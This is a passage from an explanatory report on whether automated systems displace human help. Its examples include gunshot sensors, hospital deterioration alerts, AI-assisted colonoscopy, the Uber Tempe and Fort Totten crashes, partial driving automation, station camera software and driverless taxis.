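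The published version, Topper and Ferrazares (2026), reports a 22% dispatch delay for calls unrelated to gunfire, which were also 9% less likely to lead to an arrest. The dispatch result is more reliable than the arrival result because about 45% of the arrival times were missing. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) likewise reports that officers recorded their arrival time for only 49.3% of the 6.5 million calls they were sent to from 2017 to 2021.

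The burden that sensor alerts place on a police force depends on how many it receives and how it responds to them. Durham's sensors added only 2.3 urgent deployments a day in the area they covered, an increase of about 2% for the city. Cook and Soliman expect any delay to other calls there to be small, and say they do not endorse an earlier version of the Chicago findings. They suggest sending one car instead of two when the sensors detect only one or two shots, unless a resident also calls. Under that rule, a resident's call would bring a second car even when the sensors had already detected the gunfire.

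If alerts were slowing the police down in Chicago, removing the sensors should have sped them up. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, led by the sociologist Rob Vargas, compared the six months before the shutdown with the six months after it. It reports that police responded 4.2 minutes faster to the most urgent calls not involving gunfire in areas that had lost their sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere.

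SoundThinking, which has a commercial interest, objects that this compares a busy summer with a quiet winter. It also points out that about two minutes of the improvement occurred in areas that never had sensors and had much less crime, and that the analysis left out gunshot calls.

The seasonal objection to the 4.2-minute figure is a good one, but the UChicago Justice Project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which largely removes seasonal effects. Responses became 2.36 minutes faster in the former sensor areas and 1.10 minutes faster elsewhere, a difference of about a minute and a quarter. Leaving out gunshot calls is reasonable when the question is whether other callers got help sooner. The objection about crime rates is harder to answer, because the busiest areas may have had the most room to improve. The analysis therefore modestly supports Topper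 and Ferrazares, whose design is stronger.

It can't show whether gunshot victims were worse off without the sensors. Peter Chico, an alderman and former police officer who wants the sensors back, asked WTTW News, "What about when there are no calls?" A working paper released in November 2026 comes closer to answering his question. According to Hecke (2026), in *Study*, six researchers examined more than 41,000 Chicago shooting victims and compared those on either side of the borders between districts with and without sensors.

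Victims on the sensor side were less likely to die, a difference that would mean about 49 fewer deaths a year. The difference could also be due to chance, and the researchers calculated that they would need about 87 years of data to settle the question by standard statistical methods. The estimate does not suggest that displaced calls led to more deaths than faster alerts prevented, but it is too imprecise to rule that out.

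### Cars and phones that report crashes

Some cars and phones also call for help automatically after a crash. Since 2018, the European Union has required new car models to include eCall, a system that phones the emergency number when the car's sensors detect a serious collision. The gunfire studies offer only indirect evidence about whether passing drivers now leave the call to the car. They suggest that people will usually still phone when somebody is visibly hurt. A passer-by also often can't tell whether the car has already called.

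Crashes would be easier to study than gunfire. A wrecked car stays where it is even if nobody reports it, so researchers could count serious crashes without relying on calls. They could then compare how often witnesses phone for help in crashes involving cars that call for help automatically and cars that do not, including crashes in which the automatic call failed.

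## Hospital monitors, alerts and the decision to call for help

A nurse whose patient is getting worse has a duty to act, unlike a driver passing a crash, who can choose whether to phone for help. Help can still arrive hours late. Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022) report in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* that patients who deteriorate in hospital often have worsening vital signs, such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, for an average of six hours beforehand.

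Many hospitals have a rapid response team of critical care doctors and nurses who come to an ordinary ward when called. Before the team can help, somebody has to measure the patient's vital signs, recognise that they are dangerous and make the call. Passing a problem to people with more skill or authority is called escalation. Machines can now do part or all of each of these steps. Everyone involved has a duty to act, so research on these steps provides little evidence about passers-by.

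### Where the chain breaks without automation

Difonzo (2019), in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, reviewed 31 studies of how ward staff detect and report deterioration. Staff often missed the first step, recording vital signs. In one study of patients who had suffered a serious event, 77% had at least one vital sign missing from their records. Staff omitted breathing rate most often, and nearly all the studies that looked at it found it in only 14% to 17% of records.

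Hospitals use early warning scores to help staff recognise danger. Each abnormal vital sign adds points to the score. In the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), a heart rate of 111 to 129 beats a minute adds two points. Although the arithmetic is easy, only 11% of trained nurses in a simulation got the score right. In another study, 18.9% of patients had wrong scores, and errors were more common when the score was high.

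Missing measurements also distort the score. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* that nurses often add up only the points they have. A missing measurement then counts as zero, the same as a normal one, so a patient whose breathing rate nobody has measured can look healthier than she is.

Even when nurses recognise the danger, they may hesitate to bypass a doctor. In one survey in Difonzo's review, 72% of nurses said they would call the ward doctor before the emergency team. In a Canadian survey, 75.9% said they would alert the responsible doctor first, and 15.4% feared criticism. A nurse who calls the doctor first has done what she sees as her duty, but the emergency team has not yet been called.

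Na, Ko and colleagues (2021) report in *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* that both nurses and doctors at a large hospital in Seoul could call the medical emergency team, but doctors made almost all the calls. The researchers infer that nurses usually told a junior doctor, who examined the patient and then phoned the team.

Doctors also delay calling for help. In one of the studies Difonzo reviewed, 29.2% of doctors' calls were late, compared with 17.6% of nurses' calls. In another, the most common reason for not calling was that staff believed they had the situation under control. Across nine studies, staff called late or not at all for between 21% and 57% of patients who met the criteria for a call, and the delays ranged from 15 minutes to 24 hours.

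In one study, 61.8% of patients died within 30 days when staff called for help late, compared with 41.9% when staff called on time. The delay may not explain the whole difference, because staff may be slower to call about patients they already expect to die.

### Alarms that staff ignore and silence that they trust

A patient monitor can measure vital signs continuously and sound an alarm, but staff may still fail to help. After many alarms that needed no action, they may respond less to new ones, which is called alarm fatigue. They may also become complacent, trusting a silent monitor and no longer checking the patient themselves.

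The number of alarms makes fatigue easy to understand. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports that emergency nurses hear an average of 150 to 200 alarms per shift, and that between 72% and 99% of them are false. Over a twelve-hour shift, that is about one alarm every four minutes.

Training seems to help a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before training and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the patient's signs, and either dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. In the other cases, nurses silenced the alarm, came late or ignored it.

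Ignoring an alarm may be sensible if almost all of them are false, because a nurse who runs to every one neglects her other patients. But she may then ignore a real one too. Alerts in electronic records have the same problem. A clinician interviewed for *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* estimated that "99% or more of them are unhelpful and ignored". According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, when Duke Hospital in North Carolina first automated an early warning score, deaths and unexpected transfers to intensive care did not fall, and nurses developed alarm fatigue.

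Complacency is harder to observe because there is no alarm for anyone to ignore. Three American nursing organisations warn that continuous bedside monitoring of children can give a false sense of security and should not replace hourly safety checks. The family doctors' organisation AAFP, which publishes the warning, gives its source as expert consensus, and nobody had shown that nurses check monitored children less often. The warning is still plausible, because people in the flight experiments neglected gauges that a computer was monitoring.

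Alarm fatigue and complacency affect different parts of the total-response formula. A monitor that just sounds an alarm brings help only if staff respond, so alarm fatigue lowers q, the chance that the machine succeeds. Complacency lowers h, the chance that staff act when the machine fails.

Suppose staff catch 60% of deteriorating patients without a monitor. They then get a monitor that detects 90% of cases, but they act on only 40% of its alarms, so alarms lead to action in 36% of cases (q = 36%). Patients are better off only if the staff's own checks still catch more than 37.5% of the remaining cases. If staff acted on 80% of the alarms, q would be 72%, and patients would be better off even if the staff's own checks stopped.

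Setting a monitor to sound fewer alarms reduces fatigue but leaves staff to notice more problems themselves. *Surveillance Monitoring to Improve Patient Safety in Acute Hospital Care Units* (McGrath, Blike and Gale, 2023) describes a hospital that lowered the alarm threshold for blood oxygen to 80% and added a 15-second delay. Audible alarms fell from 83 to 4.2 per day of monitoring. The rate of deaths from opioids suppressing patients' breathing also fell, from 0.02% without monitoring to 0.0009% with it.

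With these settings, a patient's oxygen could stay at 82% for hours without setting off the alarm. McGrath and colleagues suggest reminding clinicians who worry about this that, without continuous monitoring, ordinary wards rely on checks every four to eight hours and have no alarm in between. This comparison is reassuring only if staff keep doing those checks once the monitors are in use.

An early warning score can produce many false alarms and still miss most of the patients in danger. Wan and colleagues tested the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) on the records of intensive care patients from 208 American hospitals, using measurements taken at least 12 hours before the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went home. Only 12% of the patients it flagged died or had a cardiac arrest, and it missed 76% of those who did. The figures could be quite different on ordinary wards or with measurements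 taken closer to the emergency.

### Do nurses check less?

*From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors, found relatively few studies that established whether an alert reached a responsible clinician and led someone to check on the patient.

Early warning scores seem to make staff measure vital signs more often. *The effect of early warning scoring systems on adverse outcome* reviewed eight studies of surgical patients. Five found an increase in measurement when staff used a score, and the other three gave no figures. The increase is unsurprising, because staff need the measurements to calculate the score. But more measurement doesn't guarantee more action. *Testing effectiveness of the revised Cape Town modified early warning* describes a trial, begun in 2010, in which a paper scoring chart and training improved nurses' records and knowledge but not their responses to patients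 with dangerous scores.

The most worrying figures come from a hospital with automated monitors on 45 of its 769 ward beds. Tirkkonen, Ylä-Mattila and colleagues examined 569 visits by its emergency team in *Factors associated with delayed activation of medical emergency team and excess mortality* (2013). In the six hours before the call, staff documented vital signs for 96% of monitored patients and 74% of the others. Yet they called late for 81% of monitored patients, compared with 53% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often staff documented vital signs.

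Complacency could produce this pattern, but the patients in monitored beds were probably very different from the others. Those 45 beds accounted for 41% of the visits, about 11 times as many per bed as the rest, so their patients were presumably much sicker. Staff may have grown used to their abnormal readings or already been treating them. Alarm fatigue could also have caused the delays. The study shows that staff can call late even with better measurement, but it doesn't establish that the monitors caused the delays.

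Once sensors take the measurements, records also stop being a good guide to how often nurses visit. In *You Can't Be With Your Patients All the Time*, nurses who used wearable monitors valued being able to follow trends away from the bedside and prioritise care from the nurses' station. This may use their time well and let patients rest. But a nurse taking a patient's blood pressure may also notice that he is pale or confused. With sensors, the record could show more measurements even though fewer people had looked at him.

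Relying on a score could also discourage calls for help. Wan and colleagues describe how nurses struggle to justify a subtle concern when vital signs have not changed or a prediction model's score has not reached its threshold. Staff might then dismiss a nurse's correct suspicion because the score is low.

How often this happens is unclear. In one study in Difonzo's review, nurses first recognised deterioration by looking at the patient, then used the score to quantify it. Experienced nurses in the review of emergency nursing worried that junior colleagues would come to depend on automated assessments, but this is again their opinion rather than a measured change.

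### Systems that call the team themselves

With automatic calls, a nurse no longer has to decide whether to bypass a doctor. Like Na's and Balshi's groups, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) tested such a system, in their case on two wards of a British hospital (*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*).

| | Britain, 2017 | South Korea, 2021 | Saudi Arabia, 2022 |
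|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured | Nurses, plus wireless sensors for some patients | Nurses | Sensors, with nurses entering temperature and consciousness |
| Who got the alert | Ward nurses and the team | The team | The team |
| Patients before and after | 2,139 and 2,263 | 639 and 957 | 2,346 and 2,151 |
| Main result | Cardiac arrests fell from 14 to 2 | Median delay fell from 60 to 34 minutes | Resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days |
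| Hospital deaths | 8.1% to 6.5% | 38.5% to 27.2% | 5.4% to 4.0% |

In the British and Korean hospitals, nurses still took most measurements, so the systems could replace a phone call but not a bedside visit. Only the Saudi system could also have replaced routine visits, although nurses there had to enter a patient's temperature and level of consciousness every four hours.

The results are encouraging, but each has a plausible explanation other than the machine. Subbe and colleagues chose their two wards partly because they had high rates of cardiac arrest, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. The number of patients with orders not to attempt resuscitation also rose from 99 to 135, which could have reduced the number of recorded arrests. The increase in these orders would not explain the fall in deaths, but the evidence for that fall was weaker (p = 0.042).

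The Korean death rates cover only patients with a MEWS of 7 or more whom the team saw. After the hospital automated the calls, the team saw many more such patients, and the share who needed only advice rose from 13.4% to 37.5%. Among patients who had not chosen to limit their treatment, deaths rose slightly, from 218 to 231, while the death rate fell. The system may have saved lives, but sending the team to less seriously ill patients would also have lowered the rate. The shorter delay is more convincing evidence of the system's effect, because nurses no longer had to talk to a junior doctor before the team was alerted.

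The Saudi study compared January to August 2020 with the following eight months, so both periods fell within the pandemic but at different stages. Patients with COVID-19 were in isolation wards until they tested negative, but Balshi and colleagues did not distinguish patients who had been infected from those who had not. They acknowledge that, without randomisation, other differences between the periods could have affected the results.

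Hospitals often make other changes when they introduce an early warning system. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the New Jersey hospital group RWJBarnabas organised round-the-clock response teams as it introduced its system. Any improvement could have come from the teams, the software or both.

### How more calls can hide displacement

Even if the machine caused all of these improvements, staff might have become less likely to call. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate and staff call the team for 50 of them. The hospital then installs a system that calls automatically for 60 of the next 100. If staff still call for half of the other 40, the team hears about 80 patients. If they call for only five of the 40, it hears about 65. Both totals are higher than the original 50, but in the second case staff have become much less likely to call about the patients the machine misses.

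All three hospitals recorded more calls to the team after automating calls, but that could happen whether or not automation displaced calls made by people. As with gunshot sensors, researchers could measure displacement only by counting people's calls separately from automated ones and finding the cases the machine missed.

Na's figures allow a partial check on whether staff got into the habit of leaving calls to the machine. The Korean system called the team only for patients with a score of 7 or more, so staff still had to call about anyone with a lower score. The team saw 2,818 lower-scoring patients in the 41 months before automation and 3,023 in the 41 months after, an increase of 7%. If staff had formed that habit, the number should have fallen.

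The reasons for calling also show no sign that staff withdrew. Among patients with scores of 7 or more, calls attributed to general concern rose from 3.4% to 10.3%. Part of that rise is an artefact, because the hospital put automatic alerts in this category when no single vital sign had met the old criteria. But calls for general concern also became more common among patients with lower scores, for whom the system sent no alerts.

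This comparison is limited because the hospital may have had more patients in the later period, and it also began showing staff colour-coded scores, which could have prompted extra calls. Doctors made almost all the calls, so the figures provide little evidence about nurses. They also exclude patients who would have scored 7 or more if anybody had measured them.

### Software that detects nurses' worry

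The best evidence that an alert system helps patients comes from CONCERN, which looks for signs of worry in how nurses keep records. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the plan for its trial, explains that nurses often notice subtle changes before vital signs worsen, and then check the patient and write notes more often. Doctors may not have time to read those notes, so they may not learn of the nurse's concern.

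The software turns these patterns into a risk score every hour. In CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, says the patterns include taking vital signs more often than usual or in the middle of the night, and giving more as-needed medicines. The score lets the whole team see that a nurse is worried without her having to challenge a doctor.

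The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use CONCERN or continue with usual care, and the one-year trial included about 60,000 patients. In the units with the software, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is about one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients in the CONCERN units left hospital more than half a day earlier on average and were about 25% more likely to be transferred to intensive care.

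Seasonal changes and hospital-wide trends are much less likely to explain the result than in the before-and-after studies, because the units were randomised and ran at the same time. Wan and colleagues note that training and the display's design may also have contributed to the benefit, so the trial does not show how much came from the score itself. It also does not directly measure whether nurses became more or less watchful.

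That matters more for CONCERN than for an ordinary monitor. A sensor can detect falling blood oxygen whether or not a nurse is paying attention, but CONCERN depends on what nurses do. If a low score reassures nurses and they check a patient less often, the software has fewer signs of worry to detect, and the score may fall further. In the formula, displacement would then lower both q and h.

Such a loop was evidently too weak to cancel the benefit during the trial, but it could develop slowly as nurses come to trust the score. It would also depend on which checks they dropped. If nurses cut back on routine checks but still kept a closer watch on patients who worried them, developers could retrain the software to recognise that contrast. Retraining would not help if nurses stopped noticing which patients to worry about.

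Nurses' records can also change for reasons unrelated to worry. Gleason points out that charting habits vary between units, and that nurses on busy shifts may record vital signs long after taking them. The records could therefore become a less reliable sign of worry just when staff are most stretched. Automatic sensors could also make them less reliable, because a reading that a machine takes every 15 minutes doesn't show that anybody is concerned.

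Using vital signs as well could provide some protection, but only if someone or something is still measuring them. In Wan's intensive care data, a model that used both vital signs and the frequency of nurses' observations flagged 28% of the patients who died or had a cardiac arrest, and 26% of the patients it flagged had one of these outcomes. With the observation frequencies alone, the figures were 23% and 19%.

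### Doctors working without the AI they are used to

Automated systems sometimes stop working altogether. The review of emergency nursing found they were available between 92% and 99.7% of the time. At the lower figure, staff would be without them for almost two hours a day. Staff would know they had to manage alone, but might have lost some of the skill to do so.

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, who compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it.

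Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations with the AI off, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They could not leave the search to the AI in these examinations, so a real decline would suggest that they had lost some skill or alertness.

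But the doctors may have examined different kinds of patients in the two periods, and adenoma detection may have been changing for other reasons. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose so much skill, so a change in how they searched, or in which patients they examined without AI, might explain the drop more easily.

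By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the AI over time. *From model failure to system harm* reports that doctors also respond less to the AI's prompts as the prompts accumulate over a series of examinations, much as nurses do with alarms.

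## Automated trains, cars and stations

A doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still controls the camera, but someone who supervises an automated car or train may have nothing to do for most of the journey except watch for a failure. The flight experiments suggest that people do this badly. Investigators have reconstructed some of these failures second by second. Studies that compare what people do with and without automation are much rarer, especially for passengers and passers-by.

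### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

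| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
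| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second delay | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged as the operator took over | Began to steer |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and whenever it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record, it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

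Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. By the time the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

In an emergency like this, Uber was relying on the operator, who was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down to where her phone was, and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

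About 19 minutes earlier, the system had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator had taken control three seconds later. Like the participants who relied on the green "OK" light, she responded to a failure that set off an alert but missed a later one that came with no warning. But one quick response doesn't prove much, and three seconds would have been too slow even if the alarm had sounded as soon as the system predicted the collision.

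### The backups Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber turned these off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and varied how the woman moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, a standard car of this model also either avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

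Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made recording easier, so Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB argues that a second person could have spotted the hazard and reminded the operator of her responsibilities. In Skitka's study, pairs of students missed about as many events as students working alone, so a second person may not notice much more. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed that the operator was watching a television show.

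A camera inside the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken Uber's ban on using phones. The rate of violations cannot be calculated because Uber recorded only the checks that found one.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Moray and Inagaki defend people who check a reliable machine less often, but their defence doesn't help her much, since watching the road was almost her entire job. But the term also implies that automation caused her distraction, and that she would have paid more attention if she had been driving the car herself. That is very plausible, but the investigation had no comparable trips in which she drove.

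### Fort Totten and the alarms that cancelled themselves

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traced the crash to a track circuit, which detects whether a train is on a section of track. A transmitter sends an electrical signal along the rails to a receiver, and the control system treats the section as empty if the signal arrives. A train's wheels divert the signal, which is how the system detects that the section is occupied.

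At Fort Totten, a fault in the electronics produced a false signal that resembled the real one, so a section of track appeared empty even with a train on it. The section's detection circuit had missed almost every train in the five days since technicians replaced one of its components. On the day of the crash, a slow-moving train stopped with its full length inside the faulty section. The control system then set the speed of the train behind it to 55 mph.

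The missed trains had been triggering alarms. But Metro's control centre received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds, most of them from about 100 of the network's 3,000 circuits. Metro had classified them as minor, so the software cancelled them after a minute if nobody responded, whereas a nurse with alarm fatigue has to silence the monitor or ignore the noise. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know that a collision was coming.

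Faulty circuits created more than 1,000 non-existent "ghost" trains a week on the controllers' screens. To remove them, the software deleted any train whose signals had disappeared for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm. It could also delete a real train from the screens if the circuits stopped detecting it.

The day after the component was replaced, technicians doing routine maintenance noticed the circuit switching between occupied and vacant when no train was there. They wrote this in a logbook but didn't tell the maintenance centre, partly because the circuit had passed a test. They also assumed, without any basis, that the crew who had installed the component would come back to finish the job. This looks like diffusion of responsibility among duty-holders, but they were leaving the problem to colleagues rather than to a machine.

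The operator of the moving train was running it in automatic mode, as Metro required. The NTSB thinks she had probably come to trust the system, but it is not clear that her trust made any difference. A curve and a fence hid the stationary train, and although she applied the emergency brake, she didn't have time to stop once it was in full view.

### Why a crash cannot show displacement

When a person makes up for a machine's failure, there is often no accident to investigate, so investigators mostly see the cases in which the human backup failed too. In 2005, the same kind of detection failure caused two near-collisions close to Rosslyn, another Metro station. The train operators used their emergency brakes, but a Metro engineer learned of this only by overhearing someone mention it.

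Suppose a machine fails 100 times and people step in successfully 95 times. Then h, the chance that a person acts when the machine has failed, is 95%, but someone who reads only the five accident reports will see five people who did nothing or acted too late. Even a complete list of failures would not show how often people dealt with similar hazards when no machine was there.

The Tempe and Fort Totten investigations show how a person and a machine can fail together and which backups were missing, but not whether automation made either operator less likely to act.

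### Drivers after a month with partial automation

Studies of ordinary drivers provide a better comparison, because researchers can film the same people with automation on and off. Partial automation steers the car and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The driver is therefore a duty-holder, as Uber's operator was, but without her training.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, describes two studies it ran with MIT's AgeLab, each a month long, in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. In one, three groups of about ten people drove Volvos with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. Ian Reagan, one of the researchers, concluded that the technology was linked to more distraction in all three groups. The third group was distracted for more than 30%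 of the time it used the system, and distraction was about as common in the first two weeks as in the last two.

That is close to the 34% of the time that Uber's operator spent looking down. The measures differ, because a driver can be distracted without looking away from the road, but her inattention may have been less unusual than it seems after a fatal crash.

The evidence is less clear on whether distraction grows with experience. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study in which people driving a Range Rover Evoque were more likely to look at or pick up a phone while the car controlled its speed and following distance than when they drove manually. They became much more likely to do so as they got used to the technology, although they did not text more often. By contrast, *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers'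 experiences and behavior*, which covered five car models on two motorways in Salt Lake City, found that new users at first paid more attention to their surroundings with partial automation than without it. Researchers who tested new users for only an afternoon could therefore have concluded that partial automation makes people more careful.

None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of automation, because drivers choose when to turn the system on. They may do so on easy roads where they would have been distracted anyway, and some may turn it on because they want to use their phones.

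In the other month-long study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The researchers recorded how often the car reminded them to pay attention, escalated its warnings or slowed down because they had not responded. As the title of the IIHS article suggests, drivers quickly learned to work around these limits. A reminder may make drivers look up, but it may also teach them how long they can look away before the next warning. Newer systems may monitor drivers more strictly, so the figures may not apply to current cars.

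These studies measure attention, not h itself. They do not show how often distracted drivers miss a hazard that the car has also missed, and a month of driving by a few dozen people would probably include too few such hazards to measure this.

### Software that watches the platform

Station staff have many jobs besides watching screens, so software that analyses camera footage may detect things that nobody would otherwise see. Transport for London (TfL) tested such software at Willesden Green Underground station in 2022 and 2023. According to TfL's *Smart Station End of PoC Report*, the software used the station's existing cameras and was meant to give staff "real-time insights and notifications" about what passengers were doing.

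The staff received alerts on iPads. PoliticsHome's *Test tube* reports that the software could detect anything from discarded newspapers and coffee cups to threats to life, and Enfield Dispatch's *TfL considers using AI to improve passenger safety on platforms* adds fare dodging and weapons. Sending alerts about litter and emergencies to the same device carries the risk, illustrated by Fort Totten, that staff may get used to putting off alerts if most of them aren't urgent.

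A trial like this can establish whether the software detects what it should and whether staff find the alerts useful, but showing displacement would also require measuring what staff notice without an alert. TfL could have an actor sit slumped on a platform, withhold the software's alert, and compare how soon staff respond there with how soon they respond at a station without the software. No published trial of station cameras appears to have done this.

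At Custom House, a station on London's Docklands Light Railway, a different system monitors the track for people or objects and alerts staff in a control centre. Trains on this line normally run without a driver, so the software has no driver to make less attentive. Only the control-centre staff, or passengers who know about the system, could become complacent because of it.

Station software can displace human action only in emergencies that people would have noticed without it. If staff spot only a fifth of falls on their own, software that brings help in more than a fifth of falls would increase the number of people helped, even if staff stopped looking. In some other emergencies on the same platform, people already intervene so often that even good software could do harm if it made them less likely to act.

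### People who interrupt suicide attempts on railways

*Intervening to prevent suicide at railway locations* (Katsampa, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff or passengers interrupt at least six potential attempts for every suicide on Britain's railways. If those were the only two outcomes, people would intervene in at least 86% of cases. The real share is uncertain because this figure leaves out attempts that people survived without intervention, and some of those interrupted might have changed their minds anyway.

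Even as a rough guide, 86% is a high standard for a machine to meet. If software brought help in half of these cases, the total-response formula shows that staff and passengers would still have to intervene in at least 71% of the rest to keep the overall rate of help from falling.

These emergencies may also be hard for software to detect. For *Intervening to prevent a suicide in a public place*, Owens, Derges and Abraham (2019) interviewed 12 people whom a stranger had stopped from taking their own life and 21 people who had stopped a stranger. The suicidal people had typically shown no visible distress and described feeling "in a bubble". People interviewed for *Experiences of receiving a bystander intervention during a suicide attempt* (Cliffe, Katsampa and colleagues, 2026) also described hiding their feelings and intentions. Other passengers face the same difficulty, but they can start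 a conversation without being sure that anything is wrong.

The 28 people in Cliffe's study had all received an intervention on the railways, and they wanted interventions to be gentle and not draw more attention to them. A loudspeaker announcement addressed to one person on the platform could do the opposite, even though singling out a bystander is a good way to get them to help. A silent alert to a staff member, who then walks over and talks to the person, would fit these preferences better. In *Preventing suicides on the railways*, Mackenzie, Marsh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people who had attempted or considered suicide on the railways about what they thought worked. Designers of station software could consult people with this experience in the same way.

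Katsampa and colleagues spoke to 11 passengers and 10 members of staff who had intervened. Some approached the person themselves, while others helped from a distance, for example by calling a member of staff. If a station has no staff, a passenger who is afraid to approach a stranger may have only a help point or a phone. Fewer people would then get help because automation had removed the staff, even if passengers were as willing to act as before.

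All of these interviews are about attempts that somebody interrupted or interventions that took place, so they cannot show how many passengers noticed something and walked on. The researchers also did not compare platforms with and without automated monitoring.

There also appears to be no study of whether passengers step in or call for help less often at unstaffed stations, on driverless trains or near help points. Cameras could encourage passengers to act, as in the staged theft, or lead them to assume that someone is watching and will send help.

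Passengers do call for help from automated trains. After the Fort Totten crash, people on the two trains made the first two 911 calls, the first about five minutes after the impact. A person on a nearby street also called. But the emergency was obvious to anyone inside a wrecked train, and the trains still had operators on board, so the calls provide little evidence about what a passenger would do on seeing someone slumped in a seat on a train with no staff.

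### When the taxi has no driver

Slumped passengers are a regular problem for driverless taxis. Carlson and Lung (2026), in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*, report that emergency services in Austin, Texas, recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers, or about one every three days, during the first nine months of service by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Passengers have also had medical emergencies in driverless taxis, and at least two have given birth.

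When a Waymo passenger doesn't get out, a remote assistant looks through the interior cameras and speaks through the car's loudspeakers. If the passenger still doesn't respond, company rules often require the assistant to call 911. A human taxi driver could shake the passenger awake, but the remote assistant has a duty to act and can't touch anything. Driverless taxi companies even have to pay nearby gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open.

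The result is less direct help and more calls to the emergency services. The women in Schwartz and Clausen's experiment also shifted from helping directly to reporting, but Waymo's assistants can only report.

This shift can delay help for a sick passenger. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep during a six-minute ride in Los Angeles. The assistant tried repeatedly to wake him before calling for help, and he woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after the ride should have ended. He was fine, but someone having a stroke would have waited just as long if the assistant had responded the same way. Other people may also wait longer for help, because crews have to treat each call as a possible emergency, as with Chicago's gunshot alerts.

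Waymo also contacts the police about passengers who have not asked for help. Neuman (2026) reports in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* that the company disabled a car and alerted the police because two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking alcohol and firing toy guns from it. People who hear such stories might reasonably conclude that somebody is always watching and leave any problem in a driverless taxi to the company.

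Nobody has shown that autonomous systems displace human bystander action. The count of 99 calls in Austin excludes passengers whom an assistant or a passer-by woke without calling 911, and there is no comparable count for taxis with drivers. The effect also depends on what the driverless taxi replaces. A passenger who collapses in one is probably worse off than with an attentive driver in the front seat, but better off than alone at the wheel of their own car.

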